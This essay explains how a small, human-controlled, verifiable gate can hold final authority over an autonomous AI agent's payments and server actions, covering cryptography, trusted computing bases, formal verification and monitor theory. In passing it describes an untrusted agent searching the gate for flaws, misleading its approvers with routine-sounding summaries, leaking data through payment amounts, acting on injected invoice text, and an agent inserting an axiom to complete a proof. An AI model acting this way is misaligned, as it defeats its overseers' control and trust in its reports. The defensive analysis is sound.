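# Keeping a Small Human-Controlled Root of Trust Inside Autonomous AI Systems

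## What a root of trust is and what keeping it in human hands would require

In computer security, a root of trust is the part of a system that everything else relies on and that nothing else in the system can check. In phones and bank servers, it is a small amount of hardware and code that runs first or holds the most important keys. The same idea suggests a way to keep people in charge of AI systems that act on their own. The AI gets wide powers, but a small component under human control has final authority over how it uses them.

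Suppose a mid-sized online retailer lets an AI agent run its servers and payments. The agent installs software, rents extra machines before a sale and pays several hundred invoices a week. One small program, the gate, stands between the agent and the outside world. It holds the bank credentials and server passwords, which the agent never receives. To pay an invoice, the agent sends the gate a request. The gate checks the request against a short list of rules (a daily ceiling, a list of approved accounts, a few machines that nobody may wipe) and either carries it out or refuses. Only the finance director and the head of infrastructure, acting together, can change the rules. Either one can stop the agent by setting the gate to refuse every request. If the gate goes down, the agent can't make payments or change servers.

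Before this arrangement, a clerk approved each payment. The hand-off gives an AI system the power to act without approval of each step, and after it the gate does all the checking before money moves. The gate is authoritative, meaning its decision takes effect whatever the agent outputs. A line in the agent's instructions forbidding payments above €10,000 would not be authoritative, because it works only through the agent's own behaviour. A monitor that emails the finance director after a payment would not be authoritative either. The gate is also human-controlled, meaning only named people can change its rules. A component can have one of these properties without the other. A spending limit permanently burned into a chip at the factory is authoritative but not human-controlled, because nobody can change it. A policy document that only the board can edit is human-controlled, but it can't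 block a payment.

The two directors' control over the gate does not give them control over what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent whose training left it with an aim the company does not share would keep that aim even behind a perfect gate, and could pursue it through payments that satisfy every rule. Work on the aims themselves is called alignment, and the gate is attractive because it does not depend on that work having succeeded. The drawback is that the directors can learn rather little about the agent's aims from an uneventful year behind the gate, since an agent with bad aims could leave the same log if it had nothing to gain from making requests that would be refused.

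### Hashes, signatures and keys

The directors approved one particular program as the gate. To know whether that program is the one now running, they need some basic cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash is 256 bits long and can be written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given file; trying files at random would take around 2^256 attempts. So the directors can keep 64 characters on a sheet of paper and use them to recognise a program of many megabytes, though the hash can't be used to judge whether the program is any good.

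A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer's software generates two keys together: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, and in a sound scheme nobody can go the other way in any practical amount of time. The keys serve two operations:

- sign(private key, message) → signature
- verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject

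Most software signs the hash of the message, so even a very large program gets a short signature. Web users rely on digital signatures daily. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that a browser uses a digital signature scheme to check that it has reached the authentic website.

"Unforgeable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. According to *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), it means that constructing a correct value without the key is computationally infeasible. Anybody can sign a false rule change with their own key, but the gate detects the forgery when it checks the signature against the finance director's real public key. A valid signature could still come from a thief who has the director's private key, or from a director who has not read what she signed.

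The check is also only as reliable as the gate's stored copy of the public key, because an attacker who can replace that key with another can pass the check without forging anything. The stored key is what Shirey calls a trust anchor, a starting point that people rely on because it reached them by some trustworthy route outside the system.

### Privilege levels and the order of starting

Programs and keys are held in a machine's memory, and privilege levels determine which code may read or change them. Ordinary applications have the least privilege. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides memory and devices among applications and can rewrite any application. On a rented cloud server, a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine) normally controls each kernel. Firmware is software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating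 system, and some of it has more privilege than the hypervisor.

A checker therefore needs more privilege than whatever it checks. Osborn and Challener write in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* that "software cannot effectively verify itself". They give the example of antivirus programs, which run into trouble when malware reaches the same privilege level. The retailer's agent would be in the malware's position if it administered the gate's machine, so the gate has to run on a separate machine or at a level the agent cannot reach.

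Timing matters as much as level, because code that runs early can alter whatever it loads next. The US National Security Agency divides the start-up of a modern PC or server into six phases in the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) (UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts such machines):

1. Firmware initialises the hardware and basic resources.
2. Firmware sets up the mechanism that checks later code and begins to use it.
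3. Storage, graphics and networking come up.
4. Firmware lists the disk partitions that hold a bootable system and selects one.
5. The bootloader, a program on that partition, runs.
6. The operating system's kernel starts.

Firmware controls the first four phases of start-up, and software from the disk controls the last two. The firmware checks the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader must then check what it loads next. According to the documentation for Rocky Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, each stage of start-up runs with extremely high privilege. The retailer's gate is an ordinary service that starts after all six phases, so a good deal of other people's code runs before the directors' rules take effect.

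### The root of trust and the trusted computing base

Each stage can check the next one, but nothing checks the first. The first stage is a root of trust in the strict sense, a component that every later check depends on and that people have to assume behaves correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *roots of trust* gives two definitions. The first describes "highly reliable" components that perform critical security functions, and the second describes "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The second is safer to reason with because it does not assume the reliability that somebody still has to establish.

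The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry standard for a security chip that stores keys and start-up records, explains that roots of trust "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". The group's earlier *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) adds that each root has to function correctly without external oversight. Both documents expect competent experts to examine a root before it is put to use, but the owner cannot use the running machine to check whether its own root is sound.

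The trusted computing base, or TCB, is larger than the root of trust. It comprises all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security policy, and the term dates from around 1980. The retailer's policy is that no payment may be made outside the rules and no new rule may be added without both directors' approval. Its TCB includes the gate, the kernel the gate runs on, the firmware, the processor and the devices on which the directors sign. The other parts are easy to overlook because the gate is the part that someone at the company designed.

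Even where humans control these layers, they are not all the same people. Whoever built the first instructions a machine runs is the party that can vouch for them. The Trusted Computing Group explains that for typical systems this is the manufacturer, and that buyers rely on its reputation. So on an ordinary server, the two directors control the gate, while the manufacturer controls code that runs before it.

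### Trusted and trustworthy

A component is trusted if people rely on it and its failure would break the policy. Shirey reserves "trustworthy" for a system that also warrants that trust because somebody can validate its behaviour convincingly, for instance through formal analysis or code review. A root of trust is trusted by definition, but it may not be trustworthy.

Predictability alone does not make a component trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group uses "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour, but acknowledges that we expect a thief to behave like a thief just as we expect a bank to behave like a bank. If the retailer's gate skipped its ceiling check on every payment in a foreign currency, it would be predictable but useless as a safeguard.

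The agent also needs to be classified as trusted, benign or untrusted, the three categories Shirey uses for components. A benign component has sensitive permissions, and its designers assume that any violation will be an accident. Designers must treat an untrusted component as deliberately malicious. Most companies would probably classify a well-behaved AI agent as benign, much as they would a new employee, and a fairly crude gate is enough to catch accidents. A gate for an untrusted agent has to hold even if the agent searches it for gaps, and only that kind of gate would let people keep final control whatever the agent's goals turned out to be.

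### The argument in eight premises

The claim is that the two directors can still decide what the agent may do, and can still stop it, after the hand-off. Eight conditions must hold for this to be true.

1. The trusted part is small enough to check. People can read, test or mathematically prove correct all the code whose failure would break the policy, including the code beneath the gate.
2. Every consequential action passes through it. The agent has no second route to the bank: no old password in a forgotten file, no supplier's website with the company card on record.
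3. The unmodified part is what starts. After every restart the machine runs the gate that the directors approved, and not an altered copy or an old version with a known flaw.
4. The machine truthfully records what started. On this approach, the Trusted Computing Group explains, a machine may enter any state at all, insecure ones included, so long as it cannot misreport which states it has been in.
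5. People elsewhere can verify that record. The directors work in an office and the machine stands in a data centre, so they need evidence that an intruder on the machine could not have fabricated or copied from last week.
6. The hardware and keys underneath hold. The processor enforces its privilege levels, the chips keep their private keys secret, and nobody can forge a signature.
7. The key holders understand what they approve and are free to refuse. The finance director can tell what a new rule will permit, and can turn it down without losing her job or halting the business.
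8. All this stays true when the AI is more capable than its overseers. The first seven premises hold against an agent that writes better code than the reviewers and knows the company's systems better than the staff do.

The conclusion needs all eight premises to hold, so it is more fragile than any one of them looks. Suppose each premise has a 95 per cent chance of holding (an invented figure). The chance that all eight hold is then at most 95 per cent, and could be as low as 60 per cent if no two premises can fail together. It would be about 66 per cent if the premises were independent, but they are not, since premises 3, 4 and 5 all rest on premise 6.

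### If one premise fails

The damage depends on which premise fails. If the trusted part is too large to check, the gate may still work, but the directors no longer have grounds for believing that it does. If the agent has a second route to the bank, the gate works as designed but controls only the payments the agent chooses to send through it.

If an altered gate starts, it may ignore the signed rules the directors send it. A truthful record that the directors can verify from the office would reveal the alteration, so premises 4 and 5 provide a backup if premise 3 fails. But unless the bank credentials stay locked until the record passes inspection, the altered gate controls the money from the restart until somebody checks. Without a truthful record, or a way to verify it from outside, the alteration could last indefinitely.

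NIST's *Roots of Trust* warns that a vulnerability in any underlying component, which here includes the hardware and the keys, could compromise the security mechanisms that rely on it. At the retailer, a thief with the right signing key could pass off an altered gate as the approved one, and a thief with the key that signs the machine's record could pass off a false record as genuine. The directors would find nothing wrong in their usual checks.

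A failure of premise 7 leaves no technical evidence. Suppose the agent drafts a change to the rules with a summary that calls it routine, and both directors sign, relying on that summary. The signatures are genuine and the gate applies the new rules correctly. The log shows a properly authorised change, and no cryptographic check can distinguish it from one the directors had thought through.

Premise 8 is a claim about how long the other seven last. A broken premise does harm only if the agent or an outsider finds the flaw and is able to use it. With a weak agent, a flaw that the reviewers missed might sit harmlessly in the gate for years. The retailer could therefore pass an honest inspection at the hand-off, replace the agent with a stronger model a year later, and lose control through that flaw, even though nobody had changed the gate.

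## How small and how well checked the trusted part can be

The retailer's gate might be three thousand lines of code, which a careful reviewer could read in a week or two. Premise 1 also covers the code the gate runs on, and on an ordinary server most of that code came with the machine.

### Where the advice to keep it small comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the advice its standard form in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of economy of mechanism is to "keep the design as simple and small as possible". An error that allows unauthorized access can go unnoticed for years, because ordinary users don't try the routes that would expose it. Finding it requires reading the code line by line, and people can only read a limited amount of code that way.

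In 1981 the computer scientist John Rushby pointed out a weakness in the obvious way to follow the advice, which was to put all the security rules into an operating system's kernel and verify the kernel. Real systems also had trusted processes, which are programs outside the kernel with permission to break its rules. A backup program, for example, has to read everybody's files. Rushby counted these processes as part of the TCB, so a proof about the kernel alone did not cover all of it. He proposed instead a separation kernel, whose only job is to keep programs apart. It gives them an environment "indistinguishable from that provided by a physically distributed system", in which each program seems to have its own machine and can reach the others only through connections the designer has provided.

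The US Department of Defense turned the idea into a standard in 1983 and revised it in 1985. The standard, usually called the Orange Book, defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as "the totality of protection mechanisms" in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together are responsible for "enforcing a computer security policy". It graded systems from D up to A1. To reach B3, just below A1, designers had to leave out code that was not essential to enforcing the policy. A1 required the same features as B3 but added a formal specification and formal verification of the design. The standard placed verification of the source code under "Beyond A1", to be done "where feasible".

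In 1992, Butler Lampson and colleagues defined the TCB more plainly as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as opposed to a much larger amount that can misbehave without harm. The two definitions can include different components. Most PC firmware, for example, contains code for decoding pictures, because manufacturers let customers put their own logo on the start-up screen. Nobody designed that code as a protection mechanism, but security depends on it. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, report that their company, Binarly, crashed such decoders after seconds of fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs. The crashes led the company to flaws that could let an attacker run code before the operating system started. Lampson's definition is the right one for the retailer, and it makes the TCB a good deal larger.

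### What a present-day TCB contains

Matrosov and Pagani measured the size of shipped software by running it through a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate C, and counting the lines. SQLite, a complete database engine, came to 183,000 lines. A Linux kernel in its default configuration came to 6.5 million, a laptop's firmware to 7.1 million, and the software of a server's management controller (a separate small computer on the main board) to 8.9 million. The laptop figure matters to the retailer because the directors sign rule changes on laptops.

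A microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few jobs that need the highest privilege, has roughly 10,000 lines of code. To see how size matters, suppose, using invented figures, that every 10,000 lines contain one exploitable flaw on average and that reviewers find and fix 99 per cent of the flaws. If flaws occur independently, the chance that none is left is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number left.

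| Component | Lines of C | Flaws at first | Flaws left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microkernel | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Linux kernel | 6.5 million | 650 | 6.5 | 0.15% |
| Laptop firmware | 7.1 million | 710 | 7.1 | 0.08% |
| Management controller | 8.9 million | 890 | 8.9 | 0.01% |

Reviewers who were equally thorough with all four would almost certainly find every flaw in the microkernel, but would almost certainly miss at least one in each of the other three. To have the same 99 per cent chance of finding every flaw in the laptop firmware, they could miss only one flaw in 71,000.

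The estimate is crude. Decompiled lines differ from the lines a programmer wrote, so the three large counts are easier to compare with one another than with a microkernel's source code. Kernel code is also intricate, and may have more flaws per line than a logo decoder. Many flaws are also in places the retailer's agent could never reach. But the vulnerabilities already found are cause for concern. In Matrosov and Pagani's collection of 80,000 firmware images, which goes back more than ten years, the average number of vulnerabilities per image is falling, but 98 per cent of the firmware released in 2025 had at least one high-severity vulnerability.

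### Cheap bug-finding raises the price of size

AI has made flaws much easier to find. The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to discover and exploit vulnerabilities, every unnecessary piece of code they can reach carries 10 to 100 times as much risk. He advises making a smaller trusted computing base (TCB) the first priority. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, which quotes him, adds that the principles are the same as in 1975, but companies now have less time to act on them. A company that could once leave an oversized TCB on a five-year cleanup list may now have six months to shrink it.

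The multiplier is a guess, but good evidence supports its direction. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. The scan produced 23,019 suspected flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those the model rated serious and confirmed 90.6 per cent of them. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

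Defenders can use the same tools, and for a small program this answers Dai Zovi's worry fairly well. The retailer could have the best available model check its gate for flaws, fix everything the model finds, and repeat until it finds nothing more. It can't do that with its firmware, because only the manufacturer can issue a repair. Repairs are slow even where the code is open. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, also see no reason to believe AI bug-finding will catch every flaw, and they expect it to help attackers at least as much as defenders. An attacker needs only one remaining flaw, and the retailer's own agent may be good at looking for it.

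### What a proof covers

Testing cannot show that no flaws remain, because a 200-byte payment request can take about 10^481 different forms, far too many to test. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. For example, suppose the gate has a daily ceiling of C and has paid a total of T so far today. When a request for amount x arrives, the gate pays only if T + x ≤ C, and then replaces T with T + x. The claim to prove is that T never exceeds C.

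- At midnight T is 0, so the claim holds.
- Suppose it holds just before some request. If the gate refuses, T stays the same. If the gate pays, the check has just established that T + x ≤ C, and T + x is the new total.

So the claim holds after any number of requests, whatever the agent sends. Formal verification applies this kind of argument to real code, and a program called a proof checker examines every step. Real code makes the proof harder. If the gate stores cents in 32-bit numbers, a sum above about €21 million wraps round to a negative number, which is below any ceiling. A reviewer might miss this error, but it would prevent the proof from being completed.

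The best-known kernel with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof shows that the code meets its specification for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Later proofs showed that the specification guarantees integrity, meaning that a program can change only the data its permissions cover, and confidentiality, meaning that it can learn only what its permissions let it see. If the retailer ran its gate on seL4 and set the permissions correctly, an intruder who took over another program on that machine could neither rewrite the gate's rules nor read the bank credentials.

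These theorems assume that the processor behaves as the mathematical model describes. They also assume that the boot code, which runs before the kernel is ready, sets up memory correctly, and the NICTA proof did not cover that code. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, worked correctly, but later work removed that assumption on some processors. Finally, the specification has to describe what people want, and no proof can establish that it does.

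Formal verification stayed rare because it took so much labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the verification of seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At the same rate per line of code, verifying the laptop firmware in the table would take more than 16,000 person-years.

### What changed when AI began writing the proofs

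The effort needed to verify a kernel fell sharply in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework from scratch. AI agents wrote much of the proof under the two researchers' close direction. It is about 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The project also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

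Nobody has to read those 1.6 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that a language model can invent nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program. Premise 1 therefore no longer requires people to read every line of a verified component. They need to read the theorem, the model of the hardware and the list of assumptions instead, so these are the parts that must stay small. These parts can also contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's whole proof depends on the standard mathematical description of the RISC-V processor, in which they found a bug.

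Their theorem also leaves out confidentiality and liveness, both of which the retailer would care about. Without a guarantee of confidentiality, a program might still learn another's secrets. Liveness is the guarantee that something eventually happens, and a kernel that froze at start-up and never produced any output would satisfy the theorem. That is tolerable for payments, since a frozen gate pays nobody, but it is a bigger problem for the directors' stop order. A proof of this kind could cover the safety property that the gate makes no payment after it has recorded a stop order. But the directors also need the gate to record the stop orders they send, which is a liveness property.

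Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest verification project covered here. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed in random data to see if it causes a crash. These tests cover only the inputs tried, so the team turned them into theorems stating that no input causes a crash. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

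The proved properties are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. That rules out a very common way of breaking into software, but a program can meet every condition and still do the wrong thing. For example, a gate that skipped its ceiling check on foreign-currency payments would still pass these proofs, because it would pay the money out without crashing.

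Mistakes of that sort are logic bugs, where software conflicts with the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can exclude them if somebody writes the rules down. OpenNET reports that in the same project Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. A similar proof for the retailer would first need its payment policy written down, since most of it exists only in two directors' heads.

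Size still matters when AI helps with verification. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends codebases under 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets for AI-assisted verification. The laptop firmware is about 35 times that threshold by Binarly's count, while the gate and a microkernel together would fit within a tenth of the threshold.

### Flaws that proofs miss

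Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Verified systems have failed in several ways, even though in each case the theorem proved about the system was true.

Spectre, a family of processor flaws that researchers published in January 2018, undermined the assumption about hardware. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. Anyone able to run a program on the same processor could therefore read secrets. The model behind seL4's confidentiality proof did not include this guessing or its effects on timing, so secrets could leak even though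 the theorem remained true. Google's researchers had warned manufacturers in June 2017. Patches reduced the danger but slowed processors somewhat, and researchers kept finding variants for years.

Designers have since begun to verify processors as well. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a processor design with several cores, each running instructions out of order, gives only results that its instruction set allows. AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts. But instruction sets define results and generally leave timing open, so a design verified this way could still be vulnerable to Spectre. An easier precaution for the retailer is never to run the agent's code on the gate's processor.

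Other failures occur at the edge of the verified code. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several machines) whose creators had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. At the retailer, the equivalent would be the code that unpacks the agent's requests before they reach the verified check.

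In a recent case that follows the same pattern, ten AI agents built a version of zlib and proved it correct in the proof language Lean, according to kirancodes.me. A tester then ran the program 105 million times with Claude's help. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the application's own code had no memory errors. The tester did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the support code that every Lean program depends on.

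The specification is the hardest part to defend, because the checker doesn't test whether it is right. Suppose the agent may also submit refunds, which the gate treats as negative payments. A false refund of €50,000 lowers T by €50,000, and the gate will then pay out €50,000 more than the directors intended. T never exceeds C, so the proof given earlier is still valid. But that proof is only about the running total T, and the directors wanted to limit the money leaving the bank.

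A specification can also be empty, meaning that nothing satisfies its conditions. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce a benchmark example in which an AI system had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became a provable theorem. A gate's proof would have the same defect if it assumed conditions that no real request ever satisfied.

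An AI system asked to finish a proof can also change what it is proving. During the xv6 work, an agent that could not prove one step added the missing fact as an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. An automatic report listing the axioms exposed it. The step turned out to be unprovable because the kernel had a bug there. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by having agents write proofs, over 1,595 sessions, while people kept authority over the models and specifications. The retailer would want the same arrangement, with the directors approving the specification as well as the program.

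### What "minimal" leaves out

seL4 is small partly because its designers moved so much out of it. Drivers, the programs that operate disks and network cards, run outside the kernel with ordinary privileges. That takes them out of the kernel's TCB, but some remain in the TCB of the retailer's policy. The gate needs a clock to know when a new day starts and a disk to remember what it has paid. If the clock jumps forward, or the disk returns yesterday's total, the gate will apply its ceiling correctly to the wrong number. The network driver is less of a worry. If the gate and the bank encrypt and authenticate their messages, a corrupted driver can delay or drop a payment but can't alter one. Network cards can write directly into memory, though, and the kernel has to use a further piece of hardware to keep them away from the gate.

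Of these omissions, researchers have made the most progress on compilers. A compiler can introduce an error or hide a backdoor in a program whose source code is perfect. Several of the 2026 projects avoid the problem by proving theorems about the machine code itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did so for xv6. *SafeJIT* (2026) does so for a complete engine that generates new machine code as it runs, though it proves only that the engine is safe, not that it computes the right answers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family used in many servers. In August 2026, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod listed the precise definitions they wanted for a proof, from Rust source code down to machine code, that a hypervisor securely contains untrusted AI components. The list covered the programming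 language, the compiler's internal language, linking and loading, and the processor. A proof about the finished machine code does not need definitions of the two languages.

Nobody has an equivalent answer for the firmware and the management controller. The controller has its own processor and operating system, and administrators use it to restart or reinstall a server remotely. It therefore has power over everything the server runs, including a kernel with a flawless proof, and attackers have taken over such controllers. The firmware has similar power. The xv6 theorem assumes that memory contains exactly the bytes of the verified kernel at every start, and on a real server the firmware loads those bytes. With effort, the retailer could meet premise 1 for its gate and for a microkernel beneath it, but on a standard server it could not do so for the millions of lines of code below and would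 have to rely on the manufacturer for those.

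## What a small checking component can enforce on an AI agent

A gate with a perfect proof can still fail to protect the directors, because the agent may have another way to make a payment, or the harm may be of a kind that no rule about payments can describe. Premise 2 addresses only the first problem, by requiring every consequential action to pass through the gate. How much protection that gives depends on which rules a gate can enforce.

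### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers that held both secret and unclassified material. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that existing operating systems could not do this safely. Their designers had guarded only against accidents, so a user who could write programs could take control of the machine. The panel saw little chance of fixing such systems by adding controls afterwards.

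It wanted new systems built around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) applies the same requirements to AI agents that move money, but also allows the checking component to be well structured instead of small. A gate on a separate machine can meet the tamper-resistance requirement, but a rule in the agent's instructions does not.

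### Which rules a monitor can enforce

When an agent requests a payment, a monitor has to approve or refuse it based on what the agent has done so far, without information about what the agent will do next or why it wants the payment. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterises which policies a monitor can enforce under these limits.

Write one run of the agent as a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A policy P is then the set of runs that the directors would accept. The monitor watches the actions one at a time and halts the run before any action that would break the policy. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violation always shows at a definite step:

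- If a run is not in P, then for some n, no continuation of a₁ … aₙ is in P.

To see why, suppose an unacceptable run has no such step. Then some acceptable continuation still exists after each of its actions. If the monitor halts the run at any point, it will also halt the acceptable run that began the same way, because it can't tell the two apart. If it never halts the run, it allows unacceptable behavior.

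Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result as two conditions that an enforceable policy must meet. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complied, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

The gate can easily enforce a rule that payments above €10,000 need both directors' approval. The rule is broken only if the gate carries out a request for more than €10,000 without valid signatures from both directors, so the gate can decide by checking each request on its own.

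The gate can't enforce the daily ceiling by checking each request alone. With a ceiling of €50,000 and €45,000 already paid, it must refuse a request for €8,000 that it could accept on a day with lower spending. It therefore needs memory, which the running total T supplied in the earlier proof. Schneider models such a monitor as an automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. Here each state is a possible running total, so a gate that counts in cents has 5,000,001 states, but it can track them with a single stored number. Basin et al. point out that access rules that depend on earlier events are also safety properties, so a rule that needs memory can still be enforceable.

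A duty to act is harder to enforce than a ban. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is not a safety property, because no matter how long an invoice has waited, the agent might still pay it later. With a 30-day deadline, an unpaid invoice becomes a violation at the end of day 30, but the gate can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. extended Schneider's analysis to cover this case by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

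The theorem covers monitors that can only halt a run. Theorists later proved that a monitor able to hold back actions and insert others can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose the retailer moves money between subsidiaries in two payments and never wants a transfer left half done. After the first payment, the second could still follow, so a gate that can only halt would let the run continue. A gate that holds the first payment until the matching request arrives, and then sends both, can enforce the rule. A gate that can pay invoices itself could also meet the 30-day deadline, as long as it was running and the account had money. However, each new power adds code to the gate, which has to stay small.

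The rule "the agent's advice is honest" is unenforceable for a more basic reason. Two agents might each recommend renewing the contract with the same courier. One has compared prices and believes this courier is the cheapest, while the other knows of a cheaper one and conceals it. If both have sent the same messages and made the same requests, their sequences of actions are identical, so no policy over observed actions can accept the honest agent and reject the dishonest one. Giving the checker more memory would not help. The directors could require three quotes with every recommendation, and the checker could enforce that, but an agent could attach the quotes and still mislead them.

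Gong and colleagues sort the rules of a financial business in a similar way. Some are encodable, such as a requirement for several approvals or a waiting period before a limit rises. Others are attestable, meaning software can check who signed a claim and when, but not whether the claim is true. For example, the retailer's gate can demand a signed delivery note before it pays a supplier, but a warehouse worker can sign for an empty box. They classify the remaining matters as human, including whether a spending limit is sensible and whether an approver understood the request.

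### Secrets and borrowed authority

Two older problems show how a system can go wrong even when every access check gives the right answer.

Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in 1973. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that none of it reaches the program's author. Even if the program has no access to files or messages, it may send a bill for its work, and the amount could encode some of the data. If the program can freely choose the cents, each bill can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Lampson also identified covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

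A monitor that checks a bill for €14.37 can't determine whether the 37 leaks any of the customer's data. That depends on what the bill would have been if the data had been different. Detecting leakage therefore requires comparing several possible runs, but a monitor accepts or rejects each run based on that run alone. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides that connects Schneider's theorem to Anderson's reference monitor, lists this as an essential attribute of such monitoring.

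Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide what goes into each channel. The retailer can do this to some extent for payments. If staff create the purchase orders and the gate pays only the exact amount on them, the agent can't hide a message in the amount. The retailer can't do the same for the emails its agent writes to suppliers, because the agent has to be free to choose the words.

Norm Hardy named the other problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to put debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write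 to that file, even though the user did not. The compiler was a deputy because it acted for the user but also had its own authority, and it had no way to specify which of the two authorities a write should use.

Hardy favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, a user could have passed the compiler only files the user had a right to change. Anderson's panel had touched on the same danger in 1972, when it called for controls on the operating system itself while it acts on a user's behalf.

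The gate and the agent both act as deputies for the retailer. The gate holds bank credentials that the agent lacks, and uses them at the agent's request. The agent acts for the company while reading documents that outsiders wrote. If text in an invoice leads the agent to request a payment, the gate receives a properly formed request from an authorised agent. The gate can still refuse if the account is not on the approved list, but it can't detect whether the request reflects the company's wishes or an outsider's.

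Gong and colleagues' design, Authority-Inference Separation, limits this kind of confusion by tying each permission to one exact action. An independent checker examines the agent's proposal and issues a signed token that contains a hash of it. The component that makes the payment then acts only if four conditions hold:

- the token's signature is valid;
- the token's hash matches the proposed payment, including its amount and recipient;
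- the token has not expired;
- nobody has used the token before.

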